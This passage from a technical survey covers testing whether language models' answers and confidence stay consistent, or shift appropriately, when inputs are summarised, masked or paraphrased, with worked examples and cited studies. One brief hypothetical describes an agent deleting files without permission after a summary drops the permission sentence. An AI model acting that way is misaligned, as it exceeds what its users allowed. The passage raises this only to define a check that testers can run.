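If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 moves upwards by 0.04 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.5. He and colleagues tested six models with three kinds of instruction on forecasting questions, arguments from a debating forum and reviews of scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and material, so their beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the debating forum. Forecasts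 tended to be less accurate when M was higher. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that errors in the judge's ratings also affect the score. If the judge rates an earlier belief 0.1 too high, the following change looks 0.1 too low. Random errors of this kind push the slope below zero, so they can't explain the positive scores.

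In this test, the model did more reasoning but lost no evidence. A tester could adapt it by using the model's answer from a summary as the earlier belief and its answer from the full text as the later one. Each full text is a real example of what could have produced its summary, so the tester doesn't need an imputer. Suppose a model answers 0.9 or 0.1 from summaries, while its answers from the corresponding full texts average 0.7 and 0.3. The average changes are −0.2 and +0.2, which gives a slope of −0.5 and shows that the model is overconfident on summaries. The tester should also report the constant, because a model whose answers are 0.2 too high on every summary has a slope of zero.

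In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to new evidence. For example, they measured the probabilities a model gives to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as someone's favourite author, before and after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured the probability the model gives to that sentence when the favourite author is Austen and when it is Shakespeare. From these last two probabilities, they used Bayes' theorem to calculate how far the sentence should shift the odds between the two authors. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual shifts over 6,460 comparisons.

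The correlation coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But because correlation ignores scale, a model can have a high coefficient and still react too weakly. In the models for which Imran and colleagues list figures, the actual movements were only about 30% to 48% as large as expected. They tested only models without further training as assistants, and they again added a sentence rather than removing one.

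In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their own previous answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the model's probabilities should not shift on average, which is called the martingale property. A small Llama model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers reduced the drift, and so did training the model to match its own later probabilities. Less drift did not always mean better calibration. On one set of science questions, a model that had this training and started with one sampled answer had an average gap of 0.194 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.125 when the model simply answered once. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian reasoning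 but does not guarantee calibration.

### When the input really loses evidence

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, did remove information. He gave GPT-4o mini questions about encyclopedia passages and kept all, half, 30%, 10% or none of each passage. For every question he sampled ten answers and took the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. On 148 questions that depended on the passage, accuracy without it fell to 0.05 while confidence remained at 0.52. When asked what "AFC" stands for in a passage about American football, the model answered "American Football Conference" with the passage and usually "Asian Football Confederation" without it.

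The size of that gap should be read with some caution. The correct answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so this measure of confidence can almost never fall below accuracy. He also selected the 148 questions partly because accuracy on them collapsed. Entropy over the ten answers tracked the missing text better, and across all 400 questions the full passage removed about 80% of that entropy. But entropy is still a poor warning when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as it did for 41 of the 400 questions without the passage.

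A more precise test is to vary which evidence is missing. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, required a model's confidence to change by as much as its chance of answering correctly. They tested four models on questions that need three linked paragraphs and on medical cases with some of the findings removed. Given only the first two paragraphs, one model answered correctly just 6% of the time, but its confidence before training was 0.71. The last paragraph was decisive, but the model had treated the first two as progress towards an answer. After training on the same questions with different evidence, its confidence in that situation was 0.16.

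Measuring calibration over the whole test would not necessarily have revealed this. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with the full text and 10% of the time with a shortened one. If its confidence is 0.5 for both, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence does not indicate which text is enough. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error of a model's confidence splits into an error in estimating each question's average difficulty and an error in estimating how success changes with the evidence. Their training reduced the total squared error by 20% to 60% compared with the models' original confidence.

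These two experiments compare the model's confidence with its success, rather than with the average of its answers from fuller inputs. They therefore test whether the model is appropriately unsure, which is the purpose of martingale consistency, but they do not test the equation itself.

### When the reason for the loss is a clue

The weights in the average depend on how the information was lost. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and reports only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or only that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, both reports are true, and the person chooses between them at random.

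A roll of 1 or 2 always produces the report {1, 2, 3, 4}, while a 3 or 4 produces it only half the time. After hearing this report, the probability of "3 or 4" is therefore one third, not the half you would get by treating the four numbers as equally likely. Statisticians call a loss "coarsening at random" if every original that fits the report was equally likely to produce it. In that case, ruling out the impossible originals gives the right answer. No rule for choosing the report can meet this condition for the die, because a 1 must always produce {1, 2, 3, 4} and a 6 must always produce {3, 4, 5, 6}, so a 3 would have to produce both reports every time.

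*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows that coarsening at random does not often hold. When it doesn't, the calculation should include the process that hid the information. Each original's weight is then proportional to how common that original is multiplied by how likely it was to produce s.

A summariser chooses what to omit, so an omission can be evidence about what the original said. A fixed mask provides no such evidence because it always hides the same pixels. Suppose 10% of letters contain an unusual dose, and the summariser mentions 80% of unusual doses but only 20% of ordinary ones. Among summaries that mention no dose, the share with an unusual one is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7%. A model that still answers 10% has ignored the evidence from the omission. If the summariser instead cut the text at a random point, 10% might be right. Because the right answer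 can depend on how the summary was made, a fair test must either tell the model how the information was lost or accept any answer that is reasonable without knowing.

### When beliefs move correctly but actions jump

Martingale consistency applies to probabilities, and actions don't average in the same way. Suppose a model should warn against aspirin whenever the risk of a dangerous interaction exceeds 10%. If it estimates the risk at 12% from the full letter and 8% from the summary, it gives the warning only after reading the letter, and both actions may be correct for what it has read. But a model whose estimate falls from 90% to 20% for no good reason gives the warning both times. A test that records only the action would count the small, reasonable change as a failure and miss the large, unreasonable one.

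The threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when 2p > 1 − p, or when the probability p exceeds one third. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used such equivalences to test whether one underlying degree of belief can explain a model's decisions. They gave models 500 cases each from kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and social-science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions with a stated threshold, decisions with stated penalties for mistakes, and bets.

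For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the outputs, expressed as a single number, predicted the other outputs well. These predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models' choices tracked the inferred belief only loosely, while stronger models came closer to switching sharply at a threshold. A slight loss of information near the threshold may therefore change a better model's action more abruptly. The probabilities that capable models state were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief, so a tester can ask for one directly. Where that isn't possible, the tester can estimate the belief roughly by offering the same decision at several costs.

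### What to require of a model

The right requirement depends on what the change removed and on what the model has to do with its answer.

- The model should give the same answer when the degraded input still settles the question, as a lightly compressed photograph of a dog does. The same applies to relabellings, which lose nothing. Models don't always manage even this. In the tests in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, uncertainty stayed equivalent in at least 93.8% of cases after paraphrasing, but in as few as 70.8% after the same evidence appeared in a different order.

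- The answer should change in a matching way when the tester can write down the correct change in advance, as for an outline in a shrunken photograph or a summariser that drops every dose.

- Confidence should fall by a suitable amount when the degraded input fits originals with different answers. The target is the weighted average of the answers to those originals, including any clue in the way the information disappeared. The tester should check this over many items, because confidence can correctly rise on some of them, and should measure accuracy alongside it to catch constant models.

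- The model should ask for more information or abstain when its confidence is too low for the stakes. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses four and abstaining scores zero, answering is worthwhile only above 80%. Asking is better than abstaining when someone can supply the missing fact at a reasonable cost. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tests abstention by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". That design doesn't quite fit this requirement, because a model may have all the evidence it needs and merely find the right option missing.

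- Some rules must hold whatever is lost. A model should never consider it more probable that someone was born in Lyon than in France, however little of the biography remains. An agent that may delete files only with permission should not delete them after a summary drops the sentence about permission, even if most users would have agreed. A tester can check such rules on each degraded input separately, without the original or an average.

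## How can one tell whether a change removed anything that matters?

When a model's answer changes along with its input, the model may be brittle, or it may be responding correctly to an input that contains less information. Training a model to keep its answer can make it steadier if it is brittle, but makes it overconfident if the evidence for that answer is gone.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 automatic tests on three language models. Each test altered a text, for example by paraphrasing it, and checked whether the answer responded as expected. The researchers examined 937 of the reported failures by hand and found that about 60% were real. Many of the false alarms occurred because the alteration had changed the text's meaning. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software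 used for these tests, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the alteration and the task.

### Sufficiency and the data-processing inequality

Let X be the original input, t(X) the changed input and Y the quantity to predict. The changed input is sufficient for Y if it supports the same prediction as the original:

P(Y | t(X)) = P(Y | X).

Whether an input is sufficient depends on the question it is used to answer. A summary that names a patient's blood thinner but omits the dose is sufficient to tell which drug the patient takes, but not how much.

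The data-processing inequality implies that no change to an input can improve the best possible prediction:

H(Y | t(X)) ≥ H(Y | X).

A change that uses only X and chance cannot reduce uncertainty about Y, because anyone who has X can produce t(X) from it and make any prediction that t(X) allows. The uncertainty stays the same exactly when t(X) is sufficient for Y, and the amount by which it rises is the parity gap. For the 3 and the 8 that look identical once their left halves are masked, if the two are equally common, the uncertainty about the digit rises from 0 bits to 1 bit, so the gap is 1 bit.

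Ashiya and Malik (2026), in *Is the learner or the summary the limit?*, give an example from physics. Detector arrays record showers of particles from cosmic rays, and their archives often keep only a few fitted numbers per shower. One way to estimate a shower's energy is to draw a picture from those numbers and give it to an image network. The picture looks more detailed than the numbers but contains no additional information. In simulations, this method gave an error of 0.1227 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.1230 for a simpler model that used the numbers directly.

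### What does it cost to give every version the same answer?

Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, turn the inequality into a test of whether invariance is a reasonable requirement. Suppose each situation can reach a model in several versions, such as a full photograph and a masked one, and nobody tells the model which version it has. Let R_v be the lowest error that any predictor could achieve if it always received version v. The measure of error is log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer, so R_v equals H(Y | version v). Let R_inv be the lowest error for a predictor that must give every version of a situation the same answer. Their theorem states that

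R_inv ≥ max R_v, and therefore R_inv − min R_v ≥ max R_v − min R_v.

An invariant predictor can do no better than the worst version allows, and it loses at least the parity gap compared with using the best version.

For the proof, two inputs are in the same class if they are versions of one situation or if a chain of such pairs connects them. An invariant predictor gives one answer per class, so it can use only the class Q, and its lowest error, R_inv, is H(Y | Q). Because Q is a function of every version, the data-processing inequality gives H(Y | Q) ≥ R_v for every v. In the digit example, the full 3 and the full 8 both link to the same masked picture, so all three are in one class and R_inv is 1 bit.

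The theorem leads to two tests. In the parity test, the tester trains a separate predictor on each version and compares their errors. Parity is necessary because if one version supports clearly better predictions, requiring the same answer for both throws information away. In the reconstruction test, the tester tries to recover each version from the other. If this works in both directions, the change is a relabelling, and Karim and Chlon conclude that invariance loses no information.

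A change may discard only irrelevant details, so it can preserve everything that matters even if the original can't be reconstructed. For example, rewriting an angle of 370 degrees as 10 degrees loses the number of full turns, which doesn't matter if the question is which way an arrow points.

The argument that reconstruction is sufficient misses a case. Suppose a digit reader may receive each picture upright or upside down. Turning a picture over recovers the other version exactly, and a predictor that always received inverted pictures could read them perfectly, so the change passes both tests. But an inverted 6 looks like an upright 9, so a reader that doesn't know the orientation can't tell them apart. The argument holds if every input reveals which version it is, for instance because the tester labels it.

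### Why the tests must use everything the model sees

Karim and Chlon applied the tests to robot commands. Suppose a robot's elbow is at 40 degrees and should move to 50. An absolute command gives the target, 50, and a relative command gives the change, +10. Someone who knows the current position can convert either into the other by adding or subtracting 40, but "+10" alone doesn't determine the target.

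Reconstructing one notation from the other using the commands alone gave an R² of 0.757 (R² is the share of variation that a prediction explains, so 1 is perfect). Adding the robot's current position raised it to 0.996, and the two notations then predicted the outcome almost equally well, with R² values 0.003 apart. Relying on the first result would have meant rejecting a valid relabelling. The same mistake is possible with text. If a summary reads "continue the usual dose", the dose is lost when the summary is the only input, but not when the prompt also lists the patient's medicines.

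The reconstruction test used a linear method, so it could miss a relabelling that follows a more complicated rule. A low R² is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

They had also proposed three other transformations but rejected them all. Switching between cameras failed because predictions were much better with one camera than with another. The correct image's average rank among the candidates was 6.6 with one and 23.3 with the other. Summarising a sequence of commands, for example by its first command or its average, failed because R² for the task ranged from 0.709 to 0.986, depending on the summary. They rejected random changes of brightness and colour because these don't form a group. That is an odd reason, since their theorem applies to any set of versions, and measuring the parity gap would have been more informative.

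### What happened when the commands changed notation

For the accepted transformation, Karim and Chlon trained small networks on recordings of robots, using only absolute commands. Each network received the commands for the next four seconds and a numerical description of the current camera image, and predicted the description of the image at the end of those four seconds. They then ranked 384 candidate images by similarity to the prediction. Ideally, the true image would rank first.

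On a cabinet task with a two-armed robot, the true image's average rank worsened from 6.2 to 61.5 when the network received the same commands in relative instead of absolute notation. The rank went from 4.0 to 53.3 on a coffee task, and from 66.2 to 169.8 on PushT, a simpler pushing task where random guessing would give about 193. Increasing the training data from 150 to 1,200 examples made the cabinet network much better with absolute commands, but its predictions from the two notations agreed no more closely.

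The tests had ruled out a loss of information, so these failures are cases of brittleness. The fix was to train the network on both notations. A stronger version also penalised it when its predictions for the two notations differed. The table gives the results for the cabinet task, where a random choice among 32 candidate actions would be right 3.1% of the time. Agreement is 1 when the two predictions point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite.

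| Training | Rank, absolute | Rank, relative | Right action, absolute | Right action, relative | Worst agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute commands only | 6.19 | 61.5 | 53.1% | 15.4% | −0.178 |
| Both notations | 5.46 | 5.98 | 44.3% | 40.1% | 0.779 |
| Both, with penalty | 5.17 | 5.19 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.995 |

Training on both notations gave most of the improvement in accuracy, and the penalty mainly improved the worst cases. Karim and Chlon describe this training as restoring task performance, but it also made the network 9 points worse at choosing actions in its original notation, or 12 points worse with the penalty. On PushT, the repair improved the rank for relative commands to 85.7 but worsened it for absolute ones from 66.2 to 79.2. The theorem concerns the best possible predictors, and a small network trained on 1,200 examples may fall well short of them. The network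 also received no label for the notation, so some commands may have been as ambiguous as the inverted 6. Each result comes from only three training runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Averaging the network's two outputs worked less well. On the cabinet task, a network trained to match the averaged output had ranks of 11.6 and 15.1. These networks predict directions, and the average of several directions can be worse than any of them. Suppose the correct direction is (1, 0) and three predictions are (1, 0), (−0.9, 0.44) and (−0.9, −0.44). They add up to (−0.8, 0), which points directly away from the correct answer. Averaging probabilities is safe because the log loss of the average is never worse than the average of the log losses.

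### Certifying a change for many questions at once

Sufficiency for one question says nothing about the next, and a tester may want to use the same compressed images for many. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, show how to cover a whole family of questions. The user first decides which inputs count as equivalent, such as a photograph and its slightly dimmed copies. The family then contains every question whose answer is the same for equivalent inputs. If Z is the compressed version of X, the harm done by compression is the largest increase in error for any question in the family:

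D = max over Y of [H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X)].

A maximal invariant M(X) is a label that two inputs share exactly when they are equivalent. Dubois and colleagues prove that D = H(M(X) | Z). The hardest question in the family is therefore which equivalence class the input belongs to, and a compressed version that answers it is enough to answer all the others. Storing the class takes H(M(X)) bits on average, and each bit of extra error the user accepts saves one bit of storage. For example, a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes 1,000 bits. If no question depends on the order of the tosses, the number of heads is enough, which takes only about 6 bits.

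Dubois and colleagues built an image compressor from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. On the ImageNet photographs, it used about 1/1,100 of the space that JPEG uses. A classifier that used the compressed versions was 76.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for a strong network that used the originals. On seven other image collections, compression lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. But the discarded information can't be recovered, and the researchers warn that it may be impossible to answer questions outside the family of tasks the compressor was designed for, such as where an object's outline lies.

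They also looked for images with different labels that had compressed to the same code, and concluded that the codes kept everything needed for perfect classification. This is weak evidence because the codes averaged more than 1,000 bits. At that length, almost any compressor, even one that assigned random serial numbers, would have given every image its own code.

### Information that a model cannot use

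Models sometimes do better on shortened inputs, which seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between a problem and its question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a small Llama model could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering had fallen by 24.2%. Accuracy often fell even when the filler was blank space. Deleting the filler would improve the answers without removing anything relevant.

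Newer models can also benefit from seeing less at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared giving Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol a whole long input with letting them look up passages in a file. Across seven benchmarks, looking up passages changed Opus's accuracy by between −0.4 and +40.0 percentage points, and GPT's by between +1.0 and +30.9. The full file stayed available, so this change lost no information. But an agent that replaces a long record of coin tosses with a summary of fixed length must eventually lose some of the results.

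The inequality concerns an ideal predictor, and real models have limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without any input. The usable information is

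I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is the ordinary measure of information, and the inequality holds. With a smaller family, processing can increase it. An encrypted letter contains everything the plain letter does, but a model that can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the letter adds no information and makes nearly all of it usable. (The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so the average is never negative. For an individual item it can be, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, when the model would have done better without the input.)

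Which information is usable depends on the model. *CompactPrompt* (2025) tested a method of shortening prompts on questions about financial tables and text. The method raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 42% to 47%, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 40% to 38% and a Llama model's from 35% to 29%.

A model's improvement on a summary therefore doesn't show that the summary is sufficient. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly from full letters and 80% from summaries, while an ideal reader would get 95% from the letters and 85% from the summaries. The summaries have lost information, but the model gains more from their brevity than it loses. A parity test has the same weakness, because it compares trained predictors rather than ideal ones.

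Ashiya and Malik estimate the lowest possible error without training a predictor. They find showers whose summaries are almost identical and measure how much the true energies differ. No predictor given only the summaries could tell these showers apart, so the difference in their energies provides the estimate. In a simple trial where the lowest possible error was 0.30, the method estimated 0.300. One trained model had an error of 0.307 and another levelled off at 0.523, so only the second had much room to improve. The method failed on data with 32 dimensions, so it would not work on raw text, where near-identical neighbours are even harder to find.

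### Checking changes to text

Testers usually have to check altered texts one at a time, most directly by asking people to answer the question from the altered text. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021), people classified sentences that automatic changes had made largely incomprehensible. They were right 35% of the time on a task with three possible answers and about 49% of the time on a task with two, which is roughly chance. The changes had destroyed the evidence, so a model should not have confidently kept its original answers.

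Smaller alterations cause partial losses. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered texts and 71.9% of texts altered to fool a classifier. A tester should therefore compare the result for altered texts with the result for unaltered ones, rather than with 100%. Even alterations written by people do not reliably preserve meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that when people changed a classifier's answer by swapping words, other readers found the intended sentiment intact in only 58% of cases.

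Human readers are also limited in how much information they can use. In *LawngNLI* (2022), a set of legal texts, people's judgements agreed with the automatic labels less often for long passages than for short ones, even though the long passages contained everything in the short ones. Having people relabel texts could therefore make a summary look better than it is, because readers miss things in the original.

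Another check is whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people judged 1,072 pairs of questions that an automatic check had accepted as equivalent, and agreed with it 96.9% to 98.0% of the time. This check suits paraphrases better than summaries, because a summary almost never means exactly the same as the original.

The tester can check whether a summary still answers the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared automatic ways to do this on 115 difficult items that people had labelled. Precision is the share of a method's accepted texts that were sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient texts that it accepted.

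| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Needs the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller judge model | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | No |
| Entailment model | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Search for the answer's wording | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | Yes |

An entailment model judges whether one text follows from another. Here it rarely accepted an insufficient text but rejected more than a quarter of the sufficient ones. Such models are also least accurate on borderline cases, which partial losses are likely to create. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), their accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.5 as people agreed less. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports accuracy above 90% for two newer models on text, but also finds lower accuracy where people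 disagree.

Answerability checks have a different weakness. Joren and colleagues count a text as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, even a wrong one, so a summary with an invented dose would pass. A tester also needs to check that the summary and the original support the same answer. Checking whether the tested model answers correctly can't replace this comparison, because models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions when the text was insufficient, by guessing or from memory.

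### When one model certifies another's test

If one model decides which changes are harmless, its mistakes can cause a second model to pass or fail the test wrongly. Suppose a summary of "do not give aspirin" drops the word "not". If both models miss the change, the second gives the same answer twice and passes. If only the second model notices, it correctly changes its answer and fails.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o both to write paraphrases and to judge them. Across all types of alteration, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. For the types most likely to do damage, such as deleted or merged words, three experts also labelled 35 samples for each combination of benchmark and alteration. If 0.2% of questions were damaged, a sample of 35 would usually contain none of them, so it could reveal a high loss rate but not confirm one as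 low as 0.2%.

Comparing answers has the same problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that when a language model scores how similar two answers are, the model's errors affect the test results.

Using several judge models helps if they make different mistakes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) kept a paraphrase only if every judge model accepted it. It also used an entailment filter and a human check, and the human check agreed with the result more than 92% of the time. The human check is the more independent evidence, because judge models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

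That check should cover a random sample of the altered texts, including those on which the tested model kept its answer. Cho and colleagues examined only the reported failures, which reveals false alarms but not the cases where the model should have changed its answer and didn't. Suppose a certifier accepts 1,000 altered texts, and a human check indicates that 60 of them no longer support the original answer. If the tested model changes its answer on 80 texts, up to 60 of those changes could be correct. If it changes its answer on only 20, it looks more consistent, but it has kept at least 40 answers that the text no longer supports.

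## How is consistency turned into a number?

Consistency scores follow the logic of metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know the correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in 1998, according to *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and it entered international software-testing standards in 2022. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.2 to ten decimal places, but does know that it equals the sine of π − 1.2. A program that gives clearly different results for the two has a fault, even if nobody knows which result is wrong.

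A metamorphic relation specifies how outputs must be related when inputs are related in a given way. Invariance and equivariance are examples. Testing with these relations finds only faults that break one of the relations chosen. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which existing relations for classifiers detected only 14.8% of 709 planted faults, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

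### Eight versions of the same problem

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as reasoning agents on 19 science and mathematics problems, each presented in eight versions. One was the unchanged original, which shows how much a model varies by chance. Others paraphrased the problem, reordered its facts, expanded it with explanations, contracted it to its essentials, or set it in an exam or business context. The contrastive version, which added a comparison with another scenario or a common misconception, served as a control because it does not strictly preserve the meaning. The contracted version comes closest to losing information, though it is supposed to keep everything the solver needs.

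The researchers converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured its similarity to a reference solution. They called a response stable if the similarity changed by less than 0.05.

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Similarity to reference | Average change | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (70) | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes 4 (405) | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
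| Qwen3 (235) | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 (30) | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss (20) | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss (120) | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |

The paper concludes that larger models are less stable, but its figures clearly support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on both measures, and for Hermes the two measures give conflicting results. The contrastive version lowered every model's average score, by between 0.088 and 0.449. DeepSeek-R1's average score also fell by 0.171 when only the order of the facts changed.

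I would not put much weight on the exact figures. Each model answered each version only once, with random sampling on, so nobody can tell whether a particular change came from the wording or from chance. The similarity measure is also a poor guide to correctness. Two solutions may score as almost identical even if one ends in 12 metres per second and the other in 21.

When a problem has a definite answer, comparing the answers is more direct. For an agent that carries out tasks, the tester can compare the results of its actions, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does. For example, two requests to book the same meeting should leave the same meeting in the calendar, whatever the agent wrote along the way.

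### What accuracy hides

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about full hospital letters, then asks the same questions about summaries of those letters. The model gets 800 right from the letters, 740 from the summaries, and 700 both times. So 100 answers go from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The model gets the remaining 160 questions wrong both times, giving the same wrong answer to 90 of them and a different wrong answer to 70.

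Of 1,000 answers, 100 change from right to wrong, 40 from wrong to right, and 70 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by only 6 points, but 210 answers change. The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes, here 21%. Comparing only whether each answer is right or wrong gives 14%, because it misses the 70 changes between wrong answers.

Real models show the same pattern. *Same Question, Different Answers* compared each model's result on an original question with its most common result across paraphrases. One small Qwen3 model was 16.9% accurate on both, but its results differed on 23% of the questions. In some of those cases, the model switched between answering wrongly and declining to answer, which may matter more than switching between two wrong answers.

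The flip rate also doesn't measure which way answers change. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) studied models that judge whether a text is biased, and tested whether typing errors and similar noise pushed their verdicts one way more than the other. It compared each model's verdict on the noisy text with its verdict on the clean text, because the models already leaned in different directions. A flip in this test shows that the model was unstable, but not that its earlier verdict was right. In the hospital example, the direction matters because the summaries made 100 correct answers wrong and only 40 wrong answers correct.

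### The noise floor

Some of the 210 changes may have nothing to do with the summaries. To estimate how many, the tester runs the original letters again. If 8% of the answers change, the noise floor is 8% and the excess flip rate is 21 − 8 = 13 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token, doesn't guarantee a floor of zero. A server processes many requests together, and the grouping slightly alters the rounding in its arithmetic. This can change which token the model picks, and one changed token can alter the rest of a long calculation. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured this with a small Qwen model and 3,380 test questions. Restarting the system changed 24.6% of the texts and 1.4% of the grades, and sending the same requests in a different order changed 1.7% of the grades. Software that makes the arithmetic independent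 of the grouping reduced all of these to zero and ran about 4% slower.

Rane also tested a lossy change inside the system, storing the model's working record of the text at lower precision. This flipped 3.4% of the grades, about twice the floor. In one comparison, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, so accuracy barely changed.

One rerun is not enough to estimate the floor. Rane ran the unchanged system three times, and pairs of runs differed on as few as 25 questions and as many as 62. When the floor was based on the two runs that differed least, the third run failed the test even though the system had not changed. Rane recommends at least three runs, some of them in a different order.

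Each model also needs its own noise floor, which is the share of its results that change between identical runs. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that 5.4% of results changed between two identical runs of 14 models, and that this rate varied widely from model to model.

Comparisons with the noise floor must use the same units. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required correctly formed commands to other software. It reports that harmless changes to the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much spread as reruns, while average accuracy barely moved. However, the two spreads appear to be on different scales. The rerun figure describes the average score over 150 tasks, while the prompt figure fits differences on single tasks, which are about √150, or 12, times larger for the same number of flips.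 On a common scale, the prompt changes would cause roughly 1 to 5 times as much spread as reruns.

### Agreement corrected for chance

In the hospital example, 79% of the answers agree. If the questions have four options, random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The usual correction is

corrected agreement = (A − c) / (1 − c),

where A is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Zero then means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use this formula to compare tests that have different numbers of options. With c = 0.25, the example scores 0.72.

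But two sets of mostly correct answers agree more often than random guesses would, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the sets are 80% and 74% correct, with independent mistakes. Both are right on 0.80 × 0.74 = 59.2% of questions. If wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, they also share a wrong answer on 0.20 × 0.26 / 3 = 1.7%. Using the total as chance agreement, c = 0.61, the corrected agreement is only 0.46. Testers should therefore state which kind of chance the score corrects for. They can also estimate c by shuffling the answers across questions, as in the permutation baseline for naturality.

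### Distances between probabilities

The flip rate doesn't account for confidence, so a tester who has the model's probabilities can use total variation distance, which measures how much they change. If the model gives answer i probability pᵢ before the change and qᵢ after it, the distance is ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. With two possible answers, the distance is 0.3 if the probability of one falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and 0.02 if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

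If the tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, the distance comes out too high. For example, if a model answers "yes" half the time whatever the input, ten samples from each version will differ by 0.18 on average, although the true distance is zero. Rerunning the original input shows how large this error is.

Probabilities also reveal a problem with the noise floor. If the answers are sampled independently, the chance of a flip is 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ. The floor is 1 − Σ pᵢ² for the original and 1 − Σ qᵢ² for the changed version. Subtracting the average of the two floors from the flip rate leaves

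½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

which is zero only when the probabilities are the same. Subtracting just the original's floor can give nonsense. Suppose a model answers "warfarin" 60% of the time and "heparin" 40% of the time from a letter, but always "warfarin" from the summary. The flip rate is 40% and the letter's floor is 48%, so the excess is −8 points, despite a real change. With both floors, it is +16. The hospital example's 13 points therefore assume a floor of 8% for the summaries too.

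A distance of zero isn't always the goal, because after a lossy change the right target may be the average over the possible originals.

### Free text

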